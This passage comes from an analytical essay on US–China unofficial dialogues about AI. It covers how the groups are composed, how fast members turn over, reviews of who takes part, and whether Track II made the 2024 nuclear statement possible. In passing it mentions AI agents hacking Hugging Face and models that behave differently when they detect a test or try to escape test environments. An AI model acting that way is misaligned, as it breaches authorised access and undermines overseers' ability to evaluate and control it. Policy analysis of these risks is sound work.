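But technical knowledge goes out of date. In January 2025 Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity scholar in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, argued that existing methods would not lead to AI that matched people at most tasks, because they were mainly good at producing text and images. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Lu may still be right about the methods, but a group that had learned nothing about AI since early 2025 would have struggled to write a reporting rule for that incident.

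Former officials gradually lose access after they leave office. After several years, participants may also let a weak proposal pass because a friend wrote it, or mistake agreement among 20 friends for agreement between two countries.

### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

In July 2019, Tsinghua's CISS held a session on AI at the World Peace Forum, which the university hosts. People from Brookings then asked Fu Ying, who chaired CISS, about starting a dialogue on AI and national security, and the two teams first met that October. Xiao Qian of CISS gave this account at a public event in January 2025, transcribed in the Brookings Institution's *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025).

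Chris Meserole, then at Brookings, helped to start the dialogue because he feared that the two countries would misread each other's work on military AI. In the early rounds, each team wrote memos about how AI systems could fail, which Meserole considered among the teams' most useful work. The memos made it harder for officials to believe that their rival didn't understand the dangers, a belief that would give them an excuse to take fewer precautions themselves. The teams published nothing for the first few years. They met in third countries and, during the pandemic, by video. It helped in the video meetings that the participants had already got to know each other over dinner.

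The leadership has changed since then. By January 2025, Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's top policy official earlier in the Biden administration, had led the American delegation for a couple of years. Da Wei, the director of CISS, spoke alongside Kahl at the 13th round in Dubai in November 2025, according to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue* (2025).

Several less senior people stayed through these changes. Xiao Qian was there at the start and appeared on stage for the dialogue at a UN conference in Geneva in mid-2026. Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman both say they have been involved for seven years. Meserole left Brookings to run the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, but by his own count had taken part in 11 rounds by January 2025.

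CISS draws on a wider pool of people instead of relying on the same few every time. Xiao described nearly 30 Chinese experts who hold their own meetings and contribute even when they miss a round. Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) names 17 team members and mentions a few others who preferred to stay anonymous. The 17 include two retired senior colonels and the head of a laboratory on human–computer interaction. None is listed as working for a company that builds leading AI models.

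The dialogue's best-known product is a glossary. CISS proposed 64 terms and Brookings 42, and the teams discussed the first six, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality", in Munich in February 2024. They published the first version on 30 August 2024. CISS had reported that the teams reached a joint interpretation of 25 terms, but the Brookings Institution's *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) is one of two parallel lists in which each side gives its own definitions. Readers can compare the American and Chinese definitions but can't assume that the two sides agree.

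The American list defines a catastrophic risk as an event that would permanently harm at least 20% of a nation's population, or make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. The Hugging Face hack came nowhere near this. If the governments limited their incident channel to events that are "catastrophic" by the American definition, they would hardly ever use it.

The teams added nine terms in March 2025, apparently including "loss of control", and one more in January 2026. They were still clarifying language about loss of control at the 13th and 14th rounds. Hass told the Brookings podcast that progress had been "very jagged". Some meetings seemed to achieve nothing, he said, and then a later one was suddenly much more productive. Xiao said that new American sanctions made meeting harder and admitted that progress had been limited.

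If Hass is right, a convener shouldn't replace half the group after one dull round. But the members of a failing dialogue could also call their progress jagged. It would be sensible to wait about three rounds and then ask what has changed since the first.

More than 40 members attended the 14th round in Munich in February 2026, up from more than 30 in Dubai three months earlier. Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of "U.S.-China Dialogue on AI"* (2026) reports that they discussed loss of control, misuse by non-state actors, and AI's effects on nuclear and biological security. The dialogue began when the two governments hardly talked about AI. Since September 2026 there has been an official dialogue for it to inform, and the American side now needs members who can reach the Treasury as well as the Pentagon.

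### Dartmouth's standing task forces

The Dartmouth Conference combined old and new participants in a different way. President Eisenhower wanted Americans and Soviets to have a way to talk when official relations deteriorated, and encouraged Norman Cousins, a magazine editor, to arrange it. The first meeting took place at Dartmouth College in 1960. Large meetings followed every 18 to 24 months, with an agenda that changed with the news. The 1984 meeting had 18 Americans and 12 Soviets, according to the Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Off the record*.

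In 1981 the participants asked why the détente of the 1970s had broken down. They blamed arms deployments and regional conflicts, and set up a small standing task force on each. Saunders and Primakov chaired the one on regional conflicts, which had six or seven Americans and met about every six months. Each side opened a subject with a statement of about ten minutes rather than reading a paper, and after that nobody spoke for more than four or five minutes.

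The regional task force added Afghanistan to its agenda in November 1986. Some time later, in Moscow, its members met Yuli Vorontsov, one of the most senior officials in the Soviet foreign ministry. He questioned them for two hours about the Afghan resistance and what might happen if Soviet troops left, the day before the US Secretary of State arrived for talks on Afghanistan. A group that had only just taken up the subject would have had much less to tell him, though Saunders couldn't say what Vorontsov did with the answers.

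The large meetings brought in newcomers, who could persuade the other side when the regulars could not. In 1988, Americans were still arguing over whether Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms were sincere. For a meeting in Texas that spring, the Soviet organiser, Georgy Arbatov, brought a journalist, a sociologist, a philosopher, a soldier and a businessman along with the usual participants. Saunders thought the newcomers' personal stories persuaded the Americans that Gorbachev was serious. The Americans had heard Arbatov explain Soviet policy for years and might have discounted another assurance from him.

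Small groups are fragile, however. Saunders lost Primakov to Gorbachev's staff later in 1988. In Spencer's interview *George Sherry (Dartmouth Group), 1992*, Sherry, who interpreted at the meetings, said that Brent Scowcroft came regularly while out of office but stopped when he became national security adviser. He had also noticed that the task force on political relations was no longer meeting, and learned during the interview that its American co-chair had been ill. Each side of a small group therefore needs a second person who could take over as chair.

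The task forces evidently made the Dartmouth Conference last. Sustained Dialogue's *International Work* counts 142 three-day Dartmouth discussions by mid-2015. Brookings and CISS have copied part of this arrangement, knowingly or not, with working groups on terminology and on scenarios.

### How fast a group forgets

Suppose a dialogue has 20 seats and replaces six people, or 30%, after each round. That is a realistic rate, since about a third of the IDAIS signatories in Shanghai had not signed before. If everyone is equally likely to leave, each person has a 70% chance of staying each time. After four further rounds, the expected share of the first group still present is

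0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.24, or 24%.

On average, fewer than five of the original 20 remain.

Now suppose eight people always stay, and half of the other 12 change each time. The convener still replaces six people per round, but after four further rounds the expected number of original members is

8 + 12 × 0.5⁴ = 8.75, or 44% of the group.

The difference is larger for relationships, because a friendship between an American and a Chinese participant helps the dialogue only if both keep coming. The table assumes ten people from each country, with the core members and the departures split equally between the two countries.

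| After the first round | Everyone equally likely to leave | Core of eight always stays |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced each round | 6 | 6 |
| Original members left after four further rounds | 4.8 | 8.75 |
| Original American–Chinese pairs left, out of 100 | about 6 | about 19 |
| Original members left after six further rounds | 2.4 | 8.2 |

A group that meets every six months would take three years to hold six further rounds. The unofficial nuclear dialogue between the US and China needed three to five years before participants trusted each other enough for frank side conversations. With the same turnover, only two or three of the people who started building that trust would still be in the group after three years.

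The core pattern suits a dialogue that tests policy or prepares official talks, because this work depends on trust and on remembering earlier arguments. A group working on the AI incident channel should probably use it. Equal turnover suits technical exchanges, where a researcher with a new test can be useful immediately and last year's test may already be obsolete.

It also makes sense to change many of the specialists when the subject changes. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2025) lists electric and autonomous vehicles among the subjects of the October 2024 round of its digital economy dialogue. A year later the group discussed mobile networks instead, so an expert on electric cars would have had little to contribute. But when a group is halfway through drafting a document, the convener should replace as few people as possible.

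A core that never changes will eventually have the faults of a closed club. Both patterns bring in 24 newcomers over four rounds, but in the second none of them joins the core. The convener could replace one core member from each country every two years, choosing from people who have already attended at least twice. A core of four from each country would then take eight years to change completely. The convener should tell core members when they join that their terms are limited, so that nobody takes being replaced as an insult.

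### Younger participants and new skills

Dong Ting heard about the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue on arriving at CISS but became directly involved only in September 2023, when its working group on terminology needed help. In January 2025 Dong was a panellist at the dialogue's public event and explained why Chinese experts were often more cautious than Americans about predictions of human-level AI.

A working group on definitions is a good place for a newcomer to start because they can be useful there without much seniority. Defining "meaningful human control" takes care and current knowledge, and a younger person may have more of both. The newcomer also learns why the other side defines the term differently. A convener could also ask a young engineer to draft the imaginary incidents for the next round.

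Newcomers also have to learn unwritten rules. In *"The point is to not be diplomatic"*, a thesis based on 18 interviews with members of Asia-Pacific networks, Berezhnova (2022) found that participants have to combine diplomatic and undiplomatic behaviour and rely on unwritten knowledge. A doctoral student may not know, for example, when it is acceptable to interrupt a retired ambassador. It helps to pair each newcomer with a regular from the same country, and to let the newcomer speak early, before the regulars return to an old argument.

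The National Committee on American Foreign Policy, a New York think tank, has a separate group for younger analysts and published their views in *U.S.-China Next Generation Working Group* (2026) before the May 2026 summit. Younger analysts in a separate group don't have to defer to famous elders, but they also don't learn from them, and the elders may never read their work. A convener who runs such a group could reserve two seats for its members at each round of the main dialogue.

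New skills can change how a whole group works. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, designed scenarios for the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. They began as simple hypotheticals about accidents with AI weapons. Later, Americans and Chinese played on the same teams. Schneider wrote the scenarios so that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident, which let participants discuss how to contain it without defending their own government. Sometimes the Chinese side wrote the scenarios, which showed the Americans what worried them.

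The next gap in expertise is probably in testing. At a Brookings event in October 2026, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested technical exchanges on models that behave differently when they detect a test, and on building test environments that models can't escape (China Daily, *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, 2026). A scholar of nuclear strategy can follow such an exchange but can't contribute much to it. If the tester has to come from a Chinese university, the convener should choose that person during the current round, because clearance for the next round may take four months.

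### Reviewing the list

The convener can review the participant list twice after each round. Within two weeks, while people still remember the meeting, the convener asks each participant what they found useful and whom they have briefed or plan to brief. Six months later, the convener asks the officials and company staff who received those briefings what they did with the information. The second review matters more because participants have a reason to exaggerate their influence.

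An official may have "used" a memo by reading it, remembering it, asking a question about it, borrowing a sentence from it or changing a decision because of it. The convener should write down which of these happened. If five participants briefed 12 officials and none of the 12 remembers the idea, better attendance won't solve the group's problem.

It is easy to misjudge people from how they behaved in the room. This table gives some invented cases.

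| What the convener noticed | What to find out | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A tester said nothing for two days | Did the language, a superior's presence or the agenda keep them quiet? | Try a small group before replacing them |
| A scholar only repeated official lines | Were they franker at dinner, and do officials at home read their reports? | Keep them if they carry ideas home; otherwise offer the seat to someone else |
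| A retired official briefed four people, but nobody used anything | Do those four work on AI incidents? | Suggest better recipients, then check again |
| An engineer corrected a bad proposal but briefed nobody | Can another participant pass on the point? | Keep the engineer and find a partner with access |

Review notes that record which Chinese participants departed from their government's position could end a career if they leaked. The convener should record whether a person did the job they were invited for and leave out their opinions. The Chinese partner can review its own delegation and tell the convener only which functions need a new person.

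Someone who gives up a seat can join a pool like the one at CISS, comment on drafts and return when their subject comes up again. This option makes it easier to ask participants to step aside, and it keeps their knowledge available if a core member suddenly takes a government job.

A dialogue in Tajikistan that grew out of the Dartmouth Conference shows how to leave evidence of influence. Starting in March 1993, Saunders and his colleagues brought together people from both sides of the country's civil war. After every meeting, the lead moderator wrote an analytical memo for UN headquarters and the US State Department, and often for the UN mediators. Three participants joined the negotiating teams. The 1997 peace agreement set up a reconciliation commission based on a 1995 memorandum from the dialogue. The memorandum is better evidence of influence than the appointments because a later reader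 can compare it with the agreement.

### What researchers can measure

*Track 2 Dialogues* (Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar, 2023), an evidence review for the US Institute of Peace, describes the Tajik example. Most of the review's evidence on how ideas reach policy comes from studies of single cases, with a few comparisons between cases. A single case can show that an idea moved from a dialogue to a negotiation, but it can't easily show that the negotiators would have failed without that idea. Researchers may also prefer to study dialogues that seem to have worked.

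The evidence of how dialogues affect participants is somewhat better. Most dialogues seem to increase empathy and trust. But few researchers have run randomised experiments, the best way to measure such changes, and findings differ on how long the changes last. In some studies, the gains disappeared after participants went home, especially if the conflict continued. Nobody has shown exactly how dialogue builds trust, or whether trust does more than empathy to bring about political change.

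Participants' closeness to decision-makers did not reliably predict a dialogue's influence either. Timing mattered, because leaders are more open to new ideas when circumstances are changing. Mediators who carried ideas into official talks also mattered. Fisher and his co-authors mainly studied long, often violent conflicts between identity groups, so their findings may not all apply to experts discussing AI.

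A convener can measure whether participants come to understand the other side better, even though it can't run an experiment to test whether the dialogue influences either president. Before a round, each participant could write down how the other side would define "loss of control", then do so again afterwards and six months later. If the Americans' answers move closer to the definitions the Chinese participants give, and stay there, the Americans have learned something about the other side's views. Comparing newcomers with people who have attended for years would be especially useful.

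### Did Track II make the 2024 nuclear statement possible?

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Jack Shanahan claims that only years of Track II dialogue made this possible. That would mean both that unofficial groups worked on the idea before the presidents adopted it and that the presidents would not have agreed without them.

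The first part is well supported. In April 2024, seven months before Lima, the Brookings Institution's *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reported that the Brookings and CISS teams already agreed that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The teams had kept their work quiet partly to help the two governments gain the confidence to discuss such questions directly.

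The second part is much harder to defend. The governments were also talking to each other. They held AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, and national security adviser Jake Sullivan met China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, in Beijing in late August. Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* reports that China's account of the August meeting mentioned a second round of AI talks. Officials could have worked out the nuclear statement through these channels without Track II. The principle was also fairly easy to accept, because neither president is likely to want a machine to start a nuclear war.

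People close to the dialogue have made different claims for it. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helps fund it, seemed to credit the glossary at the January 2025 event. But the two teams announced their shared view on nuclear weapons months before publishing the glossary, so the glossary can't explain how they reached it. Kahl was more careful, saying that the principle had emerged as an area of agreement in the dialogue and that he was proud the presidents had endorsed it, without claiming that the dialogue had influenced them.

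Any effect is most likely to be found in Beijing. Schneider said at the same event that the United States had already published policies on military AI, while the group was still waiting for comparable Chinese ones. So an American commitment to human control needs less explanation than a Chinese one. If a Chinese participant's report persuaded someone in the foreign ministry or the military that the principle was safe to accept, Track II may have made a difference. No Chinese official has publicly described anything like this.

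The public record suggests that unofficial dialogues probably helped to prepare the agreement, but it doesn't show that the agreement was "only possible" because of them. Saunders, who spent years in such meetings, warned that it is "very tough" to show that they made an identifiable difference at a particular moment.

Official agreement also influenced the unofficial dialogue. At the Dubai round in November 2025, the Brookings and CISS teams started their discussion of AI and nuclear weapons from the presidents' statement. The statement had given regular participants something new to work on and a reason to invite people who knew how nuclear command systems operate.
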